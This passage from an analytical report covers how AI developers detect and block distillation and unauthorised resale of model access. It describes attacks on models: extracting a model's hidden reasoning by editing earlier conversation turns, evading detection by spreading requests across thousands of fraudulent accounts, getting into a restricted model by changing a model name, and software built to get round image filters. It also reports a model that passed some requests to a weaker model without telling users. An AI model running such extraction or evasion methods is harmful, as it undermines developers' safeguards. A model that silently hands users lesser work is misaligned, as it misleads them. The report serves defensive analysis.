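| OpenAI | No | Some of them | Monitoring for distillation and other misuse |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Usage policies that forbid distillation |

OpenAI's approach depends on the idea that a customer it knows is safer than one in hiding. Events in June 2026 give this some support. Anthropic told a US Senate committee that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. In the same month, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. Both developers believed they had found Alibaba distilling their models, although Anthropic refused to serve Alibaba's subsidiaries and OpenAI sold to them. If Anthropic's accusation is right, its rule had not kept Alibaba out, and Anthropic had to look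 for evidence across thousands of accounts with false names.

But this doesn't show that OpenAI's policy works better. OpenAI may have had thousands of fraudulent accounts too and missed them. It is also unclear whether the users it suspended were the Singapore subsidiary's own staff.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks developers should keep their most advanced models from companies headquartered in China, wherever they log in from. He disagrees with OpenAI partly about which harm matters most. Monitoring may catch a customer who collects answers in bulk to train a model, but it is much less useful against one who uses a model to get better at ordinary engineering and later shares the benefit with the Chinese military, because the requests would look normal.

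### Photo IDs and selfies

Ownership rules don't work against individuals, and in April 2026 Anthropic began checking some of them directly. The user photographs a physical government ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and takes a live selfie. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, makes a template of the person's facial geometry from the selfie and compares it with the document. The process normally takes five minutes or less, according to TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026).

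A match is good evidence that the person at the camera is the person on the document. It does not establish where that person lives, who is paying, or who will use the account later. It may not establish nationality either, because many driving licences omit it. So even if Anthropic had checked every user this way, it might not have been able to apply the June 2026 export-control order only to foreigners.

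Anthropic does not check everyone. It may ask users to verify their identity when they try to reach "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, and for other safety or compliance reasons, according to its help page. Its spokespeople have described narrower use than this wording allows. One said in April that the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Another said in June that they were for a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to appeal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

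There is a strong case for checking users selectively. Claude has tens of millions of monthly users, and any check will turn some honest people away. If 1% of honest users failed, Anthropic would wrongly refuse about 200,000 people by checking 20 million, but at most 1,000 by checking only 100,000 flagged accounts.

A selective check is limited because Anthropic has to suspect an account before it can ask. The accounts it attributes to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Qian says she could still use Claude from mainland China without meeting the check. She is one harmless user, but the region rule excludes users like her.

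### Borrowed identities

Some account sellers have responded to the checks by using AI to forge documents and faces. Others recruit real people to pass the checks. This is harder to stop because the document is genuine, the face matches it, and the deception begins only when someone else starts using the account.

Qian's evidence that this happens with Claude is thin because, as the newsletter article *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out, it consists largely of interviews and circumstantial evidence. Her account does have a documented precedent in Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identified its users by scanning their irises. Merchants collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for less than $30.

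If a borrowed identity for Claude cost about the same, roughly $30, the check would not put a reseller out of business. It would add 15% to the cost of supplying an account on a $200 monthly plan, provided the account lasted the month. But if Anthropic closed each account after three days, the reseller would need ten identities a month, which would cost $300, more than the subscription itself. So an identity check deters resellers mainly when the developer also finds and bans their accounts quickly.

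People who let others use their faces to pass these checks may be harmed far more than they benefit. Qian warns that someone can resell the images for use in opening fraudulent bank accounts, inventing employment records or making deepfakes, and the person pictured may then face the legal consequences. A developer that tightens its checks increases demand for such images and so exposes people who may never have used Claude to these risks, though this doesn't make the checks wrong.

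### The cost to honest users

Customers who do nothing wrong also have to trust Anthropic and Persona with their documents. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them in some cases, such as when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic promises not to copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. But people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Illinois law treats facial geometry as biometric data, and a company that collects it without valid consent can owe between $1,000 and $5,000 each time. A class action under this law cost Facebook $650 million in a 2021 settlement.

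The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected. Separately, about 2,500 of Persona's files were accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

Some honest users fail the identity check for reasons such as a blurred photograph or an expired passport, and Anthropic lets them try again. Others have no document that qualifies. The company rejects digital IDs, temporary paper IDs and student cards, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may be unable to pass.

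A user can also pass the check and still lose the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban. A student who opened an account in Shanghai and has since moved to Paris could prove her identity and still be banned for this reason. She could appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's description of the verification process gives no figures for failures or successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell how often the process wrongly refuses people.

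In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market research company Forrester expects some users to leave for developers that don't ask for ID, or to run open models on their own computers. It thinks a strong identity check is out of proportion for someone who wants a summary of a football team's tactics, but more reasonable for high-risk uses, such as in banking and healthcare.

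### Vetted access to the strongest cyber models

Developers ask for the most proof when a model is unusually good at cybersecurity. An engineer who wants to repair a company's software and a criminal who wants to exploit it can both use such a model to find flaws, and their requests may look identical. The developer therefore has to consider who is asking and why.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work under its Project Glasswing.

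OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people who could show that they were cyber defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals can apply, as can companies on behalf of a team. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills, the defensive work they plan to do, and the OpenAI workspace they will use. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Approval isn't automatic, and the level of access varies by applicant.

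OpenAI also requires its own approval when a customer uses the programme through Amazon's Bedrock service. Without this requirement, customers could use a cloud platform to avoid OpenAI's vetting.

OpenAI continues to supervise customers after approving them. *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its company application form, commits applicants to answering further questions both before and after they gain access. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may restrict some capabilities for customers whose arrangements prevent it from seeing how they use the model. This restriction could be awkward for a security firm that wants to keep its clients' weaknesses confidential, but if OpenAI couldn't see how the model was used, it would have to rely on what the applicant wrote on the form. OpenAI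 expects its vetting, alongside its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to stop all of it.

Anthropic's short list left out most of the people who defend computer systems, including many in small organisations that could not easily pay for equivalent help. OpenAI's programme can reach them, but each additional approval adds to the risk of misjudging an applicant or of an approved user losing control of an account.

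### The Mythos leak

Limiting Mythos to a short list of approved users did not keep it secure either. Bloomberg, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, reported that a handful of unapproved people were using the model. Fortune reported that one of them was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, which gave the group part of the access it needed. The group got the rest by guessing where the model was, based on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

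According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic was still investigating the reported access through a supplier's systems but had found no evidence that it had affected Anthropic's own core systems. The unauthorized users reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

The reports suggest that the vetting itself did not fail, since nobody had approved these people. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said that they had reportedly needed only to change a model's name. If that is right, the supplier's systems accepted credentials issued for other work without checking whether the holder was allowed to use Mythos. A stricter application process would not have helped. Anthropic would have had to tie permission to each person and check it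 on every request, including requests from its own contractors. The group had used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, so Anthropic had either not noticed the intruders or not yet managed to shut them out.

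## Finding and cutting off individual accounts

After a customer has got past the checks, a developer can still watch the account's traffic for signs of abuse, which are the starting point for enforcement in individual cases. The developer then works out which accounts belong together, tries to identify who runs them, bans or restricts them, and may warn other companies. Most of the public evidence concerns distillation, because developers have published far more about it than about ordinary use through relays.

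### Signals and linked accounts

A provider can rarely identify a distiller from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

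Some signals come from what the user asks for. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for people who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Other signals come from how the account is used. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI advise developers to compare each subscription's usage with its price. They also advise looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise.

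All of these signals have innocent explanations. A company testing its own chatbot scores responses too, and a start-up may hit its usage limit on the day it launches a product. Developers therefore look for several signals together, and for links between accounts.

The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was spreading the work across accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. Such links can mislead, because employees of one firm may share an internet address, a company card and standard prompts. A shared card is much more suspicious if the account holders claim to be unrelated.

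A developer that links accounts can ban many at once. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI closes a whole network when it finds one, so one exposed account can get the rest banned. But banning a network can also cut off people who only wanted help with their code. Anthropic found one proxy service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

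### Attributing a campaign

A developer can ban a network of accounts once it knows they break its terms, but it needs to know who is behind them to accuse a company publicly, report it to the government or refuse its business elsewhere.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had high confidence that Chinese developers were behind three campaigns. The campaigns used a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its evidence included request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request.

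| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence particular to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive queries | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
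| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 1%, but DeepSeek may have gained more than its share suggests. It had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can guide another model's training directly. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact, because adding one model's answers to another's training is difficult and sometimes makes the second model worse.

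A simple limit on volume would also miss some campaigns. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each made at least 3,400 exchanges on average. The other two companies must have had more than 23,000 accounts between them, averaging fewer than 600 exchanges each, which is well within ordinary use. Moonshot's accounts were busier, but their coordination was harder to detect because they were of several types and reached Claude in several ways.

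Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The MiniMax case has the most detail because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models, so this proves little by itself, but the campaign's match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence.

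In June 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, well above the February total for all three companies. The February bans evidently had not ended large campaigns, though nobody knows how much larger the later ones would have been without the bans.

Only one case in Anthropic's September threat report involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, and that case was distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports another discovery, which had little to do with training. Queries to Moonshot's Kimi models were routed to Claude, including a request linked to the Chinese army for analysis of surveillance footage. Moonshot's service had in effect become a relay to Claude for people who thought they were using a Chinese model.

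The joint advisory adds StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the list of companies. The three agencies accuse six companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. This makes Anthropic's June accusation more plausible, but the agencies may have relied partly on what developers told them, so the two accusations may not be fully independent.

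Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies date one set of DeepSeek's activities to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and say it was used to train the R1 and V3 models. But their list of the models that DeepSeek distilled includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its own models, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so no account ban could have kept Moonshot from using it. These errors make the advisory a poor source for exactly who copied what and when, but they don't undermine the general charge, which several developers support.

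### Bans and their speed

OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose considerably over the summer of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. It attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The increase is hard to interpret because OpenAI may have become better at finding accounts, distillers may have been trying harder, or operators may have replaced banned accounts with new ones that OpenAI then banned too.

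The time an account survives is more informative, but developers have published only scattered examples. Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, dates the earliest activity OpenAI saw to the first week of July, so that campaign may have run for weeks or months. A stolen key can also keep working for a long time because it belongs to a real customer with a history. Anthropic describes an extortion group that used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

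An illustrative calculation shows why this time matters to a relay operator. Suppose the operator pays $230 for each account, made up of $200 for a monthly plan and $30 for a borrowed identity, and gets no refund after a ban. Suppose also that the operator's customers can get $100 worth of usage a day from the account, valued at official prices. All of these figures are assumptions. The operator breaks even when

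price per dollar of official usage = account cost ÷ (daily usage × days before the ban)

| Days before the ban | Usage obtained | Break-even price per dollar of usage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3,000 | 8 cents |
| 10 | $1,000 | 23 cents |
| 3 | $300 | 77 cents |
| 2 | $200 | $1.15 |

At Qian's usual market price of about 14 cents, each account would have to last just over 16 days. If the developer bans accounts after two days, the operator has to charge more than the developer. Some customers would still pay because they cannot buy from the developer, but those who came for the discount would leave.

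Limiting usage has the same effect on resellers as banning accounts faster. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that Claude's $20 monthly subscriptions had let heavy users run costly automated agents at a flat price. Anthropic pushed these users towards paying by usage, and it had already capped how much subscribers could use in a session at busy times. It did this because computing power was short, but the changes also made subscriptions less useful to resellers. If a cap halved daily usage in the example, the break-even price for an account lasting ten days would rise from 23 to 46 cents.

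Free credit changes the result. Suppose an operator can open an account for $5 and receive $100 of credit. The operator breaks even at 5 cents per dollar of usage, and if it can use up the credit in an hour, a ban after two hours comes too late. If the developer limits new accounts to $10 of usage a day and bans this one after two days, the operator gets only $20 of usage and must charge 25 cents per dollar to break even. Making free accounts harder to get also helps. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the account types it found abusers exploited most often.

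Operators can cover these costs without raising prices by switching customers to a cheaper model without telling them, or by selling stored requests and answers. Unchanged prices after a wave of bans could therefore mean that the bans did nothing, or that customers are getting a worse service for the same money.

### Sharing findings

A ban by one company may just send the traffic to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers spread their work over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see.

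Anthropic says it passes technical indicators, such as internet addresses or patterns of requests seen in a known campaign, to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shares similar indicators with other developers. Sharing helps companies identify who is behind a campaign as well as block it. In February, for example, partners confirmed some of Anthropic's findings.

Sharing indicators between developers can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly links an honest customer to a campaign and the others act on the warning, the customer may lose several services at once. An appeal to the first developer would not necessarily restore access to the others. Companies can reduce this risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate rather than to ban.

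### Confining the model's reasoning

In October 2026 Anthropic described defences that also reduce how much useful material an account can collect before Anthropic bans it. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the defences had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

The defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. This reasoning can show a student model how to solve a problem, while the answer shows only the solution. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI describes a test of how much the reasoning adds. Its researchers trained some copies of the same student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and others on what a user normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's use of tools.

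The student models that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests after the first stage of training. After further training, OKDIARIO reports, they did better only when allowed the most computing OpenAI tested, and the other students did better with less computing. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably makes distillation less valuable, but a distiller can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

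The Claude API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software cannot read them, but it sends them back with each new message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. The API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a thinking block match those that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the block and continues.

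On several recent models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. A distiller who loses an account can no longer continue its saved conversations on a new one with the reasoning intact. Anthropic also stops older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

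Anthropic introduced the check on edited conversations in stages. On models such as Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to API accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic found distillation most concentrated among new accounts. On the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account. It also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so moving to one of those cloud platforms does not avoid the check.

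This has made work for honest developers. Many programs shorten the early part of a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools midway, any of which can trigger an error. Anthropic has added features that do the same jobs without causing the error. A developer can also let the API drop the thinking blocks, but Claude may then use many more tokens.

The change affects a relay only slightly. If the relay moves a customer's conversation from one pooled account to another, Claude loses the earlier reasoning. The customer still gets an answer, though it may be slower and use more tokens.

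### Classifiers, caps and charges

Anthropic added a two-stage classifier, a program that examines requests and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how such a system works in a different safeguard. The first stage uses little compute. It checks signals inside Claude while it handles each request, and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful second classifier. The whole system increases compute use by only about 1%. The distillation classifier may differ in detail, but a second stage would also reduce the number of honest requests it blocks. If the first stage wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed one in twenty of those, the system would block only 0.1% of honest requests.

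Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage, and charges for some blocked requests. The charges began on September 24, 2026, and apply even when the customer gets no answer. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic charges only where it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

OpenAI's tests suggest why charging for blocked requests might work. OpenAI had six AI models attack its systems automatically and adapt their methods as they went. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. An attacker needs about two attempts per success at 54%, but about 500 at 0.2%. If the developer charges for blocked requests, the attacker may have to pay for most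 of those failed attempts.

In these internal tests, the model and its safeguards changed together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. People with time and a strong motive may also find methods that the automated attackers missed.

Enforcement also costs the developer money. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. This gives its account some credibility, since a company has little commercial reason to refuse that much business. However, it would also lose business in the long run if rivals could copy its models.

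### What the fall of 90 to 99% measures

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This figure does not measure how many people use Claude through relays. A student in Shanghai who uses a relay to get help with a program is not trying to extract Claude's reasoning and would hardly notice the new defences. Relay use could have stayed the same or grown while the extraction of reasoning fell by 99%.

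The figure also leaves out final answers, which distillers may still collect. Anthropic made the measurement itself, on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that distillers may have moved to other suppliers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers switched to a method it had not noticed, the measured total would fall even if the real total did not.

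Even if the figure is accurate, bans explain only part of the fall. Anthropic also changed the product by restricting thinking blocks for every new API account. This did not depend on identifying distillers, so it resembles closure by rule much more than case enforcement. Anthropic had been banning networks since at least February, and in September the three agencies still described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The large fall came after the product change, but Anthropic introduced the classifier and the charges at around the same time and has not given a separate figure for each measure.

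Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic. The defences also cannot undo earlier losses. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber operations.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. At a rate of 0.1%, it would block 10,000 out of ten million legitimate requests. If Anthropic charged 5 cents for each blocked request, honest customers would pay $500 in total. The interruptions would probably harm them more than this small charge.

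The errors would affect some users more than others. A person who asks one question a day would almost never encounter them, but an automated coding agent may send 200 requests in one job. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 18% of such jobs would be interrupted at least once. People who test AI models or study their reasoning would probably encounter more errors than average, because their requests look more like a distiller's.

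The less distillation there is, the larger the share of blocked requests that are legitimate. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of distillation requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the ten million legitimate ones, or 10,000. If distillers send a million requests, it blocks 950,000 of them, and only about 1% of all blocks are mistakes. If distillers send just 10,000, it blocks 9,500 of them, and more than half of all blocks are mistakes.

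A blocked request therefore becomes weaker evidence against its sender as the defences work better. A developer that has driven away most distillers should require more evidence before banning an account than it did at the height of a campaign.

### Degrading answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, without the users noticing, to make the answers less useful for training.

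*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes one way to make a model's output harm a student model trained on it. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a range of possibilities, each with its own probability. The method shifts these probabilities towards tokens that will harm the student, while still favouring tokens that were already likely. The developer has to balance damage to the student against answer quality.

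Secretly giving an operator poor data has a practical advantage over banning it. A banned operator knows that the developer has found it and opens another account, while one that receives plausible but poor data may keep paying for it and train a model on it. The advantage may not last, because the agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures. But the checks take time and money, and a distiller that cannot trust its data may have to discard some of it.

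The objection is that some honest users will receive altered answers. They may put a subtly worse answer into a product or a medical summary without knowing anything is wrong, whereas after a refusal they could complain, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. If the 10,000 mistakes in the earlier example were altered answers instead of refusals, they would do far more harm.

Anthropic faced a version of this objection in June 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, a 319-page safety document revealed that the model would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. AI researchers and other users criticised this, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The next day Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened and give API users a reason. It also apologised, saying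 "We made the wrong tradeoff".

The case is only a partial parallel. Anthropic was restricting a subject, not targeting suspected distillers, and its customers received honest work from a weaker model rather than answers designed to do damage. In one respect this makes the precedent more worrying for covert degradation, because users objected strongly even to a milder measure that Anthropic had disclosed, though only deep in a long document. But someone who runs thousands of accounts under false names has a much weaker claim to a warning than a researcher using an account openly.

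Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so the change did not satisfy everyone. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had argued that outsiders should have full use of the model for AI development and that the leading company should abstain from using it that way. But the episode shows that a developer can limit what users get and still tell them about it.

If developers alter answers in secret, they should at least require strong evidence, beyond a classifier's output, that an account belongs to a distillation network. Some ordinary customers would still be affected, because proxy networks mix them with distillers. A programmer who bought access through a relay would get the altered answers too, and could not tell whether the relay or the developer was to blame. Academics who use unofficial services would have the same problem, and they could publish the developer's deliberate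 errors as the model's normal performance.

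## Acting against resellers and single companies under existing law

Developers can close accounts, but they lack the power of governments and courts to seize servers, freeze cryptocurrency wallets and arrest people. American law already provides several ways to use that power. Most require proof of something beyond using a model from the wrong country, such as theft, a lie or a threat to national security. Export law could restrict the use itself, but only if hosted access counts as an export, which lawyers dispute.

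### Whether hosted access is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian items that also have military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can put an item on a control list, or restrict an unlisted item because of who will use it and for what (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

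Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Some disclosures inside the country also count. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer, this counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. "Technology" here means information, such as a machine design, needed to develop, produce or use another item.

The user of a hosted model receives text, not the model's weights, source code or design. To call this an export, the government has to show either that the model itself reached the user in some sense or that the text was controlled technology.

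BIS's past guidance supports the opposite view. In a January 2009 opinion, quoted by the consultancy TIMEWELL, BIS wrote that renting out computing power falls outside its rules because the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A November 2014 opinion applied similar reasoning to software. The lawyer DeButts summarises it as confirming that a provider can let foreign customers run controlled software on its servers without exporting the software to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these two opinions and a third from 2011, and that all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. But Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* points out that each opinion answered a particular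 set of facts and that BIS never meant them to cover every use of the cloud.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) updates the earlier opinions by warning that access to advanced chips for training AI models may require a licence. BIS was worried about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. Someone who rents a chip remotely never receives it, so the statement weakens the idea that remote use is always exempt. But it concerns training a new model, which is very different from querying a finished one.

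Rozenshtein gives the government its best argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. The regulations already cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer may be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item, and the model's developer has sent it abroad. This reading would cover only a small share of answers, since most users want help with things that aren't controlled. Rozenshtein argues that to justify blocking all foreign users, the government would have to show that the developer's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

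The government could also argue that if a rival can rebuild some of a model's abilities from enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then giving access is a slow way of releasing the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing a model with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from it. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

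The comparison works well for a foreign engineer in California. It is weaker for a user in Shanghai, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country can still require a licence. It is weaker still for a company that has collected millions of answers and trained on them, because that company has carried out the extraction in practice. But the company ends up with a different model that has some of the same capabilities, and no past guidance treats that as a release of the original.

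Lawyers even disagree about whether a control on model weights still exists, though such a control matters little for hosted access. The Biden administration created one for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Harvard essay says the rule was rescinded. The National Law Review found that BIS had only announced that it would not enforce the rule, and that the text was still in the regulations in July 2026. The Review seems to be right, because Commerce's own regulatory plan referred to formally rescinding the rule in the future.

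Critics of the government's position also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. They argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power. The bill is some evidence for their view, but legislators sometimes write a law just to remove a doubt.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, 2026, after the government's order cut off its access to Fable 5. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its own law firm. A future challenge would be difficult. Cremean argues that courts defer to agencies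 on exports, and the 2018 act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had no power to act, which is harder than showing that it acted unwisely.

Under the published rules, ordinary use of a hosted model looks much more like a service than an export. Fraud is therefore a safer charge against a relay operator than an export offence, which a court could dismiss on legal grounds before a jury heard the facts.

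### What a case against a reseller must prove

| Tool | Who can use it | What they must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | The developer | The operator accepted the terms and broke them, causing a loss | An operator who bought accounts from a merchant may never have accepted anything |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecutors; victims with losses of at least $5,000 | The operator knowingly used a computer without permission, or went beyond it | The developer may have opened the account itself |
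| Wire fraud | Prosecutors | The operator intended to get money or property through a lie that mattered, and used electronic communications | Someone else may have told the lie |
| Domain seizure | Prosecutors; companies that obtain a court order | Enough evidence to persuade a judge that the site serves an unlawful scheme | A registry abroad can ignore the order |
| Civil forfeiture | Prosecutors | The property is more likely than not connected to a crime | The property must be within reach |

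Stolen keys make the easiest case. The key's owner never gave permission, and the bill proves the loss.

Accounts under false names are harder to fit into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by looking up a license plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A relay operator could likewise argue that he had only misused an account the developer gave him, and the developer would reply that it gave the account to a person who did not exist.

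Wire fraud fits better. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who wins a contract through an important lie can be guilty of fraud even if he didn't intend to cause the other side a financial loss. An operator who lies to Anthropic about where his customers are could therefore commit fraud even if he pays full price. Anthropic's published region rule would help show that the lie mattered. Someone who shares a subscription under his own name probably hasn't lied to anyone, so the developer could rely only on its contract with him.

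### Microsoft's suit over stolen Azure keys

A company can sue resellers before it knows who they are, as Microsoft did in December 2024. Its complaint, filed in a federal court in Virginia, accused ten unnamed people of collecting stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service and selling access. The group had also written software that helped customers generate images Microsoft's filters would have blocked. Microsoft relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and on copyright, trademark and racketeering law.

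American courts let a plaintiff sue unidentified defendants as "John Does" and then demand records that may identify them. The court also let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure disrupted the group and produced evidence, because members speculated online about who the defendants were and some wrote to Microsoft to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people outside the United States. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer cases to American and foreign police.

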